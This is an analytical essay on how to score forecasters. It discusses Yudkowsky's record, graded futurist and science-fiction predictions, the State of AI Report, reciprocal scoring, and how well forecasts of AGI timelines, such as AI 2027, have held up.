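The AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but called the conclusion of Garfinkel's post "transparently false". He argued that forecasting in a new field is very different from forecasting the weather, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry". In his view, most researchers with cleaner records have them because they never made any big claims. He also thought that grading people this way favours those who say little or who report a cautious blend of everyone's opinions instead of their own.

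In reply, Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky is an unusually original thinker, but denied that this gives his probabilities unusual weight. For example, the first person to take the covid lab-leak theory seriously is not necessarily the best judge today of whether it is true. Pioneers may be attached to their ideas, and they may have been early because they were overconfident and believed the idea before the evidence justified it.

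This seems right, and Ngo's own proposal partly concedes it, since he would correct Yudkowsky's probabilities before using them. He gave an example. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the main claims behind his research, and other researchers are 10% sure. Someone who thinks that Yudkowsky is twice as confident as he should be can cut his figure to 45%, give that 30% of the weight, and give the other researchers 70%:

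0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%

Someone who gave Yudkowsky no special weight would have stayed at about 10%. Giving him that weight therefore makes the research look twice as valuable, which Ngo considered a small difference when deciding what to fund in such an uncertain field.

Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, thought the differences could be enormous. Preventing extinction by a pandemic matters in only one future out of 10,000 if the chance of doom from AI is 99.99%, but in one out of two if the chance is 50%. Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's considered estimate was nearer 95%, but even then the pandemic work is only a tenth as valuable as it would be at 50%. Shah came to accept that people could reasonably divide their money and time among several forecasters' views according to how much they trust each one. But he pointed out that lowering someone's share from 50% to 30% would still redirect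 a fifth of the total.

A list of one forecaster's failures can't show how much to lower trust in him. Garfinkel wanted readers to trust Yudkowsky no more than other researchers, but nobody had compiled a similar list for them. One commenter, who also thought Yudkowsky overconfident, asked for the names of ten people who deserved at least as much deference. Garfinkel later conceded that he had done too little to support his main claim and could have presented the post simply as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability. Two bold and badly wrong forecasts are a good reason not to take Yudkowsky's stated confidence at face value, but a weak reason to rank him below researchers whose old forecasts nobody has reviewed.

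### How the same record makes two lists

After the discussion, Garfinkel explained how he had found his examples. A few years earlier, he had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the history of the field. He came away thinking that some dramatic and confident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage, and was surprised to keep hearing that Yudkowsky's record was exceptionally good. When he started writing, he used the examples that "immediately came to mind". He then realised that they could easily be a biased sample and that more thought might turn up successes. He didn't want to spend the time on a thorough count, so he labelled the examples cherry-picked.

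The bias can be very large. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 40 predictions a 75% chance and gets 30 of them right, which is perfect calibration. An admirer lists ten of the successes, and a critic lists the ten failures.

| Predictions | Came true | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 30 | 0.19 |
| The admirer's ten | 10 | 0.06 |
| The critic's ten | 0 | 0.56 |

Everything on both lists is accurate. But a random draw of ten from the 40 predictions would produce the critic's list only about once in 850 million tries. Two lists that look just the same could also come from the record of a much worse forecaster, who got only ten of the 40 right. A reader who knows the total can infer from the critic's list only that at least ten predictions failed, so the hit rate was at most 75%. Without the total, the reader can't set even that limit, because ten failures out of 1,000 would be a superb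 record.

Garfinkel thought cherry-picking was normally bad, but fair when someone is already greatly respected and often draws attention to their own successes. This is partly right, because readers who have seen only the admirer's list learn from the critic's that the hit rate is between 25% and 75%. Garfinkel's examples are therefore enough to rebut the view that Yudkowsky is nearly always right. But after the discussion, Garfinkel still held that the record suggests "a substantial bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions". That is a claim about how often Yudkowsky makes such mistakes, so supporting it also requires counting the times he didn't make them.

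### Grading futurists from a fixed list

Graders can reduce this bias by choosing whose predictions to grade before finding out how they did. The programmer Dan Luu tried this in an evaluation published in September 2022, starting with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He left out six, including Stephen Hawking, whose predictions were mostly too far in the future. Several others had made predictions too vague to score.

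Luu graded the rest strictly as written. Every part of a prediction had to come true, and a statement that something "may" happen didn't count as a prediction. By this standard Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expects technology to improve at an ever faster rate, got 4 out of 59 right, or 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% on roughly the first half of a 1997 book, and Patrick Dixon, who writes about business trends, scored 10%.

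Kurzweil has claimed an accuracy of 86%. A business partner of his counted 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", and cited the same Wikipedia page from which Luu took his 59 predictions. Luu suggested that many futurists build their reputations by making many predictions and mentioning only those that came true. For example, someone who is right 4% of the time can make 500 predictions and advertise 20 successes.

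Strict grading is also biased, because it fails a prediction with several parts if any one of them is wrong. Luu failed Kurzweil's prediction that by 2009 people would be using computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books, because he accepted only the books. Four independent parts that each have a 70% chance will all come true only 24% of the time. Luu also graded alone, and he didn't look up a few of Kurzweil's predictions because he thought they could hardly change the result.

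Earlier assessments had used several graders. Open Philanthropy (2017) described a study by Richard Albright in which eight experts independently judged all 100 technology forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a 1960s book, on a five-point scale. Stuart Armstrong recruited volunteers to grade 172 predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2009, and their options included "weakly true" and "weakly false". In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment". Armstrong reasoned that even 30% accuracy would be much better than chance because the predictions did not answer yes-or-no questions.

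Luu had hoped to compare good forecasters with bad ones, but found no good ones on Wikipedia's list. So he added some from memory, such as the software engineer Steve Yegge, who got 4.5 out of 9. He concluded that accurate forecasters know their subjects deeply, while the futurists mostly applied one or two big ideas to everything. This may be true, but it is the least secure part of his study because, as he acknowledged, he had gone back to choosing people he remembered for being right.

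### Were the science fiction writers any better?

A few months earlier, Arb Research, a small research firm, had graded the non-fiction predictions of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and reached a more favorable verdict. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, commissioned the work. He was arguing, partly from long-range forecasts about AI, that this could be the most important century in history, and he wanted to know whether anyone had forecast well over such long periods. He preferred to study people who had left many predictions and who were known for being interesting at the time rather than for having turned out to be right.

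Leech (2022) reported in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". A prediction earned 2 points if it was unambiguously right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was unambiguously wrong. Arb checked the grades and offered a bounty to anyone who found a mistake. The work took about eight person-weeks, five of them spent collecting the material.

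Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine*, gave Heinlein a hit rate of about 35% and was unimpressed by his correct predictions. Clarke's hit rate was similar to Asimov's, but Clarke's correct predictions seemed less impressive. Karnofsky admitted that he had no clear benchmark for "fine" and that others could look at the same predictions and disagree.

Luu objected that Karnofsky had left ambiguous cases and near misses out of the calculation, arguing that a near miss is still a miss. If 30 predictions out of 100 are right, 40 are wrong and 30 fall in between, leaving out the last group raises the hit rate from 30% to 43%. Luu also found that Arb had given full marks to vague statements, including one that something "may well" happen. But he accepted that the three writers would still score significantly higher than his futurists after corrections for near misses.

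Luu and Karnofsky were partly asking different questions. Luu's standard suits a reader deciding whether to rely on a particular prediction, while Karnofsky's suits one who wants to know whether the forecasters had any idea where technology was heading. Neither could say how well an ordinary well-informed person of the time would have done on the same predictions, so it is hard to tell whether 35% is a good result or a bad one.

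Language models may make such studies much cheaper. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer gave OpenAI's o1 model a newspaper article by Asimov in which Arb had found 14 predictions. The model found ten and gave seven of them the same score as Arb. This sample is too small to show much, since seven out of ten is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Spicer had also adjusted the instructions to bring the scores closer to Arb's, so the agreement looks better than it would on a new text.

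Models have improved a lot since o1, so finding explicit predictions is unlikely to remain the hard part. Spicer was less sure about implied predictions, and many of Yudkowsky's are implied. A model that read everything Yudkowsky had written could at least list his successes alongside his failures. People would still have to decide how generously to grade his predictions and whose writing to assess the same way for comparison.

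### What does 33 out of 69 mean?

The State of AI Report avoids many of these problems. Its authors never reword their yearly predictions afterwards, and in the next edition they grade each one and explain the verdict. They count 33 of their 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses, which gives a score of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits. They grade themselves, and they warn readers to be suspicious of the partial hits. The latest batch had five partial hits and only two full hits, so that year's score is 20% without half credit and 45% with it.

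Even if every verdict is fair, it is hard to say whether 48% is good. The forecasters argue that a coin flip is the wrong benchmark, because most of their predictions are about unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition, and anyone could score well by predicting that nothing unusual will happen. The economist Bryan Caplan has done something like this with public bets. According to Luu, he had won all 23, mostly by waiting for other people to say something extreme and betting against it. His perfect record shows good judgement about which bets to take, but not that he knows more about the future than someone who is right about half the time on harder questions.

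The authors' defence is plausible, but they didn't write down how likely they thought each event was, and no rival did either. Suppose they had given every prediction a 70% chance, and count the partial hits as misses. Against a rival who had given every prediction 20%, their lead would be

33 × log₂(0.7/0.2) + 36 × log₂(0.3/0.8) = 8.7 bits

The authors would be 10.5 bits behind a rival who had said 50% every time, so the same 33 hits could be strong evidence for or against them.

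Many of the misses were also more early than wrong. In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. The report graded this a miss a year later, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. It doesn't claim credit for the prediction, on the grounds that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". If it had given separate probabilities for one, three and five years, it could have lost points for the date and still earned some for predicting the event.

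## Why are forecasts of AI timelines hard to score?

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are harder to score than forecasts of events with a clear date, such as the American export controls on chips. AGI may be decades away, people disagree about what would count as AGI, its first arrival can happen only once, and most forecasters spread their probability over so many years that almost no date would prove them wrong.

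### Waiting for the answer

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 2050 as their median date for AGI, so finding out whether they were right could easily take 24 years. Unlike weather forecasters, who get a result every day and can learn from their mistakes, AGI forecasters must wait for the final outcome unless people grade the intermediate steps, as they have done with some detailed scenarios.

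Forecasts made far in advance are also harder to grade when they come due. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for studies that had graded large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He wanted to know how far Open Philanthropy, where he worked, could rely on such forecasts when making grants. He learned little from the old ones, partly because many were too vague. One forecast from 1964 was that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asked whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count.

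Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. One 1967 forecast was that about 232 million people aged 14 and older would live in the United States by 2000. The graders found two sources for the true number, but their figures differed substantially, and one covered only people aged 15 and older.

The old forecasters had also rarely said how confident they were. Usually nobody had recorded what a simple extrapolation, or an ordinary educated person, would have predicted at the time, so Muehlhauser couldn't tell easy forecasts from hard ones. Few of the projects planned to check their results. Someone who publishes an AGI forecast today can avoid most of these mistakes, but will still have to wait to find out whether the forecast was right.

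### Who decides that AGI has arrived?

In 2022 Jotto999 wrote that he had heard several people in effective altruism say AGI forecasts had no risk of ambiguity, because everyone would know when AGI arrived. He thought they were too confident in the dramatic scenarios they imagined. Even Metaculus's AGI question, which was far more precise than most people's predictions, had flaws that could have made it impossible to resolve. Barnett had proposed ways to fix them.

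The events of September 2026 support Jotto999. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the "AGI era". Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. The ARC Prize team had tested the model on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar environments whose rules the model must work out. According to *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026), the team said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

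Astra's result on that benchmark also shows that a seemingly precise question can be ambiguous. The model scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that let it keep its reasoning between requests. 吴 considers both scores genuine, but thinks the lower one is closer to measuring the model, while the higher one measures a whole system built around it. If two people had bet on whether Astra would pass 90% but hadn't specified the set-up, both could have claimed to have won.

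Forecasts of AI timelines are hard to score partly because definitions of AGI differ. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Google DeepMind grades systems on separate scales for performance and generality. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a stricter definition that covers every desk job. Astra probably fails it, since it scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test based on office workflows. Forecasters using different definitions could therefore disagree about whether AGI has already arrived.

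Hu Zhe argued in 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) that disagreement over whether AGI has arrived proves it hasn't, because the argument would stop if it had. Waiting for agreement would be a simple way to resolve forecasts, but if AI improves gradually, it would favour people with long timelines, because the last doubters will be convinced long after the first definitions are met. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expects AGI to blend into existing growth so smoothly that people won't find a turning point even afterwards.

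Another solution is to appoint a judge. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in a 2022 tournament with 169 superforecasters and domain experts. One question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Someone can resolve the question by asking Bostrom, but the forecasters had to predict how he would use the term "AGI" as well as what AI would be able to do.

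### Two forecasters and one event

Suppose everyone agrees on a definition of AGI. In January 2022, one forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already arrived, and another gives it 3%. This is a big disagreement, since the first forecaster's median year is 2028 and the second's is 2044.

In a year without AGI, the 3% forecaster had given 97% to what happened and the 10% forecaster had given it 90%. The 3% forecaster therefore gains

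log₂(0.97/0.90) = 0.11 bits

a year, or about 0.5 bits over five years. If AGI arrives in the sixth year, 2027, the 10% forecaster gains

log₂(0.10/0.03) = 1.74 bits

and finishes about 1.2 bits ahead.

| What happens | Who is ahead | By how many bits |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI by the end of 2026 | 3% forecaster | 0.54 |
| AGI arrives in 2027 | 10% forecaster | 1.20 |
| AGI arrives in 2032 | 10% forecaster | 0.66 |
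| AGI arrives in 2038 | Level | 0.01 |
| AGI arrives in 2045 | 3% forecaster | 0.75 |
| No AGI by the end of 2052 | 3% forecaster | 3.35 |

A lead of 1.2 bits multiplies the odds by 2.3, so an observer who initially trusted the two forecasters equally would be about 70% confident in the 10% forecaster after seeing the event they had disagreed about.

The evidence is so weak partly because AGI can arrive only once. Someone who gives rain a 10% chance on 200 different days can count how many were wet, but AGI's arrival provides only one date to check. Luck can therefore easily decide which forecaster scores better. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 3% chance of arriving each year and another gives it 10%. If the true chance is exactly 10%, the first forecaster still has about a one-in-six chance of being ahead when AGI arrives. If the true chance is 3%, the second has a 40% chance of being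 ahead.

The other reason is that both forecasts are wide. The middle 90% of the first forecaster's probability runs from 2022 to 2050, and the second's from 2023 to 2120, so any date from 2023 to 2050 falls within both ranges. A more specific forecast would be easier to test. Few people have good reason to give AGI a 50% chance of arriving in a particular year, but someone who did so at the start of 2027 would score 4.1 bits more than the forecaster who gave it 3% if AGI arrived that year, and about one bit less if it didn't.

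Disagreement about what counts as AGI can affect the score more than years of results. If a judge accepts Brockman's view, AGI arrived in 2026 and the 10% forecaster is ahead by 1.3 bits. If the judge rejects it, the 3% forecaster will be ahead by 0.54 bits at the end of the year. The ruling therefore shifts the score by about 1.84 bits, more than three times the shift from five years without AGI.

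### Sceptics who are right until the end

In his written exchange with Christiano in 2021, Yudkowsky complained about sceptics who keep saying that some achievement will not happen in the next 5, 10 or 20 years. He said that they are usually right for a while, because most years are not the year it happens, but that they keep predicting this until shortly before it does.

Suppose a sceptic predicts every January, starting in 2001, that AGI will not arrive within five years, and it arrives in 2030. The predictions from 2001 to 2025 are correct, and the last five are wrong. At the end of 2029, the sceptic has 25 expired predictions, all correct. Someone who had written "no" every year without thinking about AI would have the same record. The predictions also overlap, so the 25 cover only 29 years, or fewer than six separate five-year periods.

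The same goes for an enthusiast who says every January that AGI will arrive within five years. This person is wrong 25 times and then right five times. Someone who said "no" for most of the period and changed to "maybe" a few years before the event would show better evidence of foresight.

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could reliably predict what AI would be unable to do more than about two years ahead, except in very clear cases. He had once asked a group of leading AI researchers to name the least impressive thing that AI definitely could not do within two years. They fell silent until one of them named Winograd schemas, puzzles that require working out what a pronoun refers to. The prediction was correct, but AI reached the stated level of performance the year after the two years ended. Yudkowsky asked Christiano whether he could predict further ahead than that.

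Christiano replied that his pessimism had no fixed horizon, because it depended on how long and robust the trend he was extrapolating was. For software that proves mathematical theorems, he could rule things out only over a fairly short period, since researchers had spent little on it, could still use vastly more computing power and had few past results to extrapolate from. He could do so over a longer period for a more mature technology. He said he would become less confident in his denials as the systems came closer to the goal, and perhaps much more confident if spending rose from a million dollars to a billion without getting them close.

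This answers Yudkowsky's question well, and it implies that some denials deserve more credit than others. A forecaster earns little credit for denying that a mature technology will suddenly leap ahead, because that denial is usually safe. To justify denying that AGI will arrive within 20 years, a forecaster needs a trend that will hold that long, and forecasters disagree about which trend leads to AGI.

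### Does short-range accuracy carry over?

Because AGI forecasts take so long to resolve, an obvious alternative is to score forecasters on questions about the next year or two. Some people had told Jotto999 that such questions can't show how good someone's judgement is over longer periods. He replied by imagining two groups of forecasters, one well calibrated on three-year questions about AI and one not. He argued that both groups might turn out to be guessing on 30-year questions, but that anyone who did better than guessing would more likely come from the calibrated group.

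That is plausible, but most of the evidence about skilled forecasters doesn't show how much more likely it is. The term "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, a series of tournaments in the 2010s, and Muehlhauser notes that most of its forecasts were for events only one to six months away.

The best direct evidence comes from world politics. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) graded forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Participants gave the probability that each of about 20 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test explosion. The 1997 participants also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede. The researchers counted 15 participants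 as experts on nuclear proliferation and nine as experts on borders.

The table gives their Brier scores. The "base rate" columns show what someone would have scored by giving every country the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which the change happened. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so the base rate is a demanding benchmark.

| Years ahead | Nuclear: experts | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: experts | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
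|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Accuracy fell as forecasts looked further ahead, but even the 25-year forecasts beat the base rate. At 25 years, proliferation experts gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that did not, while the other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. Accuracy declined faster on the border questions, where experts had no advantage even at five years. These results give some support to the idea that people whose knowledge of a subject improves their short-term forecasts keep part of that advantage over longer periods.

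The support is modest, though. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters what they call a "sporting chance", and they warn against sweeping conclusions. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. Pakistan and North Korea were on the 1997 list, but Pakistan held its tests the following year and North Korea within a decade, so the 25-year scores partly count the same short-range knowledge a second time. Nuclear proliferation is also an easier subject than AGI in one important way, since by 1988 several countries had already built a bomb and experts knew roughly what a weapons programme looked like.

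The participants in 1997 also estimated the chance of nuclear war. The proliferation experts gave it 5% within 10 years and 11% within 25, while the others gave it 13% and 18%. No war came, so the experts scored better. If one had broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues add that nobody can tell whether the yearly risk was 5%, in which case the world was lucky, or a billion times smaller. Similarly, people with long AI timelines will outscore their rivals every year until the year AGI arrives.

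Knowing that the experts had the better record also would not have helped a reader with the more distant future, because both groups gave similar forecasts. The experts' average estimates of the chance of nuclear war were 29% within 50 years and 40% within 100 years, and the others' were 30% and 42%.

After 38 of the 172 questions in its 2022 tournament had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute compared people's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks, including the risk from AI by 2100. The correlations were close to zero, so identifying the most accurate people so far would not have settled whether to worry about those risks. Short-range skill may still be useful over long periods, since nobody knows yet which long-range estimates are right.

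### Scoring forecasters against each other

When an outcome is too far off to wait for, tournament organisers can score forecasts against other forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) suggest recruiting people with strong track records and dividing them into two groups that do not communicate. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer they come. Someone who expects the other group to research the question carefully should do the same and report the result. The organisers can then pay out at once, even on questions such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century.

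The method can reward people who don't do the work. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize if they all give the same answer to the pandemic question. They would win if they all built serious models and answered 500 million, but also if they all did a quick search and answered 100 million, or did nothing and answered zero. In each case, none of them could gain by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues rule out the lazy answers by assuming that at least one person always does the work, that the others know this, and that everyone who does the work expects it to lead to the same answer.

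The last assumption fails for AI timelines. Kokotajlo and Erdil have both studied the question in depth and still give very different probabilities. A forecaster who believes that AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 but expects the other group's median to be 20% will score best by answering 20%. The score will never show whether 60% was the better estimate. The designers hope to avoid this by using skilled forecasters, whom others have no reason to think biased, but in the timelines dispute many skilled people think that many other skilled people are biased.

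The method has done well in an experiment on short-range questions. Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people online to predict ten quantities, such as the price of oil and the temperature in New York, less than a month ahead. They promised one group prizes for accuracy, a second group prizes for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third group prizes drawn at random. On the main measure, the second group was as accurate as the first, and both beat the third. The second group did slightly worse than the first on another measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates. People can therefore make good forecasts while trying to match a panel, at least when the panel's members are known to be good at that kind of question.

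A second study used the method on questions that nobody can resolve, which is its real purpose. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many American lives various policies would save from covid. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. They also forecast total deaths, which people could check later. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, but nearly 379,000 people died. For 2021 it was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people died in the first nine months of that year. In a survey afterwards, seven of the 19 respondents said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs.

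Two groups who read the same news and reason in the same way will tend to agree whether they are right or wrong, so their agreement doesn't show whether they share a mistake. Scoring AI timelines by agreement is also circular. It relies on a panel of forecasters with proven skill, but they can have proved it only on questions that have resolved, nearly all of which were short-range. The organisers would have to assume that short-range skill carries over to forecasting AGI before they could score anyone.

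## Can a long-range forecast be graded before its date?

A forecaster who describes what will happen on the way to AGI, or publishes the model behind a predicted date, makes claims that people can check years before that date. Kokotajlo uses such checks to revise his forecasts as well as to grade them. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes a method of writing a detailed account of the future, waiting, and then checking whether events are roughly following it. If they are, the forecaster estimates how much faster or slower they are moving than predicted and shifts the remaining dates to match.

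Sometimes someone other than the forecaster has to supply the intermediate steps. Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by early 2027 without predicting what progress would look like before then. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a researcher who gave this about a 6% chance worked out what would need to happen first. A critic's steps are weaker evidence than the forecaster's own, because Anthropic can reply that it never expected progress to follow them.

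Adding detail gives people more to check, but it also makes the whole account less likely to be true, as with Kurzweil's predictions in several parts. Suppose a scenario contains 53 independent claims and each has a 90% chance of coming true. About 48 of them probably will, but the chance that all of them do is

0.9⁵³ = 0.4%

The claims in a real scenario depend on each other, so they tend to be right or wrong together. Even so, a long scenario is unlikely to be entirely right. Graders therefore have to judge how close it came, which is much more subjective than grading a yes-or-no question.

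### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo published an essay predicting the world in 2026 in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He worked forward a year at a time, asking what would plausibly follow from the year before. Collier went through the results with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). He told her that a full story is "way less likely to be true" than a few specific claims, but that writing one had made him think of questions nobody was asking, such as what chatbots would learn to say about their own feelings.

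Several of his predictions did very well. He expected companies to spend over $100 million on training a model in 2023 and earn it back within about a year. He thought that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger than about letting them work longer before answering. The models would work in groups he called "bureaucracies", which resemble today's AI agents. He also predicted American restrictions on chip sales to China, though he expected them in 2024 and they came in 2022.

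Other predictions failed. He expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but the shortage got worse. He thought AI propaganda and censorship would drive political groups onto separate internets, and he now says he was probably wrong. He also expected companies to train agents on games such as Diplomacy, but they mostly used coding, maths and web research.

Some predictions can't be settled even now. Kokotajlo said his predictions about chip factories weren't quantitative enough for him to tell how wrong he had been. He also thought AI propaganda might be as widespread as he had predicted without anyone noticing, or might be negligible.

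The blogger Scott Alexander, who worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right", and then listed exceptions. Spicer (2025), who was not on the team, reached a less flattering but still good result in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, after identifying 35 predictions about 2022 to 2024 and grading them on the scale that Arb had used for the science fiction writers.

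| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The share of fully correct predictions fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third. Spicer also rated the difficulty of each prediction, and rated every failure "speculative but on trend" or harder. Technical predictions seemed to do better than those about society.

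Spicer spent only about an hour on the verdicts and relied mostly on intuition. One of the 35 items, that in 2022 "the hype is building", would be hard to get wrong. Spicer marked as wrong a prediction that chatbot hype would fade in 2024 as user growth slowed, but a reader thought it was completely right. Spicer also changed several scores after showing a draft to Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, so the grading wasn't fully independent. The resulting hit rate of 54% is as hard to interpret as the State of AI Report's 48%, for the same reasons.

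### AI 2027 and its pace

*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues on 3 April 2025, tells a more detailed story over a shorter period. In the story, AI takes over coding early in 2027, and superintelligence follows by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians were already later, so they expected the world to run somewhat behind the story.

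In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the 2025 predictions in its own scenario, AI 2027. For the numerical predictions, it estimated a pace of progress, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. AI 2027 had a leading AI company worth $500 billion by June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, about six months after publication. Dividing two months by six gives a pace of about a third.

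Their overall figure was about 65%. They had predicted a best score of 85% for mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, above the predicted $18 billion.

The overall figure depends on how the results are averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. The AI Futures Project averaged within categories first so that these seven related predictions would not dominate the result. Averaging all 15 together would have given 75%, and taking the median would have given 84%. The project chose the method that gave the lowest of the three figures and published the other two, even though it was grading itself and had a motive to choose the most favorable one.

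The grade also depends on which version of a prediction is used. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, estimates how long a coding task can be, in human working time, before an AI's success rate drops below 80%. This measure was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from the forecasting team's April 2025 model. But the team had originally published a graph with an error, and the measure was growing at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in that graph. A strict grader would use the original curve because it is the one readers saw.

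The worst result was for uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up AI research. Second Thoughts, a blog, noted that uplift was at only 17% of the predicted level, and objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centres, which are weak evidence of what AI can do in practice. Replying to a similar comment, the AI Futures Project said it had overestimated uplift at the start of 2025 because METR had not yet published a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. By the end of the year uplift was about where the team had thought it started, so the team thought the low grade was arguably too harsh as a measure of the year's progress. The grade is still fair for the forecast, because a wrong starting point is also an error.

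The AI Futures Project judged most of the verbal predictions to be on schedule, but some were easy. The graders admitted that the description of how companies train a model to follow written rules was already accurate when the scenario came out. Readers disputed other grades. The graders considered AI's ability to help make bioweapons "on track" because Anthropic had moved to a stricter safety level, but one reader pointed out that Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for the stricter level. Another reader asked how often companies would have to update their models to fulfill a prediction that they would do so "frequently".

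The AI Futures Project used the 65% to work out new dates. In the story, the takeoff starts 21 months after publication and ends at 33 months. Dividing both numbers by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Progress at 65% of the story's pace was still faster than at least one member of the team had expected. The story had a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027. At a steady 65% pace, it would arrive in early 2028, but Lifland's median was 2030.

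*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the figure to between 70% and 90% in August. The two grades are not directly comparable, because the new one excludes the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025. SWE-bench had been one of the clearest misses among the benchmarks.

Their biggest error in August was about how many Americans would name AI as an important issue in a survey. The survey had shown no increase, but they suspected that it was a poor measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. A reader trusted the survey more than the team's impressions, because the people the team hears from are unusually interested in AI. One team member agreed that outsiders should trust the survey more, but suggested that the team could have left out public opinion, since it doesn't affect how fast AI improves.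 That rule is sensible for measuring the pace of AI, but it would have been more convincing if they had adopted it before seeing the result.

### Fifty-three predictions and several hit rates

Outsiders have graded *AI 2027* too. An early attempt, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found that everything predicted for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September, and called this a delay of about one month. The scenario was only four months old in August, so a one-month delay means that events moved at about 80% of the predicted pace.

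The most systematic outside record is *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026), posted on LessWrong in April. Its creator, who has no connection with Kokotajlo's team, extracted 53 predictions and labeled 14 confirmed, 3 ahead of schedule, 10 on track, 4 behind, 13 "emerging" and 9 not yet testable. The creator added the first three groups together and reported that 27 of the 53, or 51%, were doing well.

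Other totals are just as defensible. Leaving out the untestable predictions gives 61%, leaving out the "emerging" ones as well gives 87%, and counting only those already confirmed gives 26%. The labels may also understate the delays. The creator wrote that most predictions about AI's abilities were running late, yet only four of the 53 were marked as behind. Either few of the 53 concerned abilities, or some late ones were given a more favorable label.

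Predictions that came true too early count as successes here. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before an AI did so in the forecast's story. That is evidence of fast progress, but someone grading the forecast's dates would call it a large error.

AI agents collect evidence for the tracker every week, and its creator approves each label change. The creator also uses the AI Futures Project's grades as a reference where possible, so agreement between the tracker and those grades is not independent confirmation.

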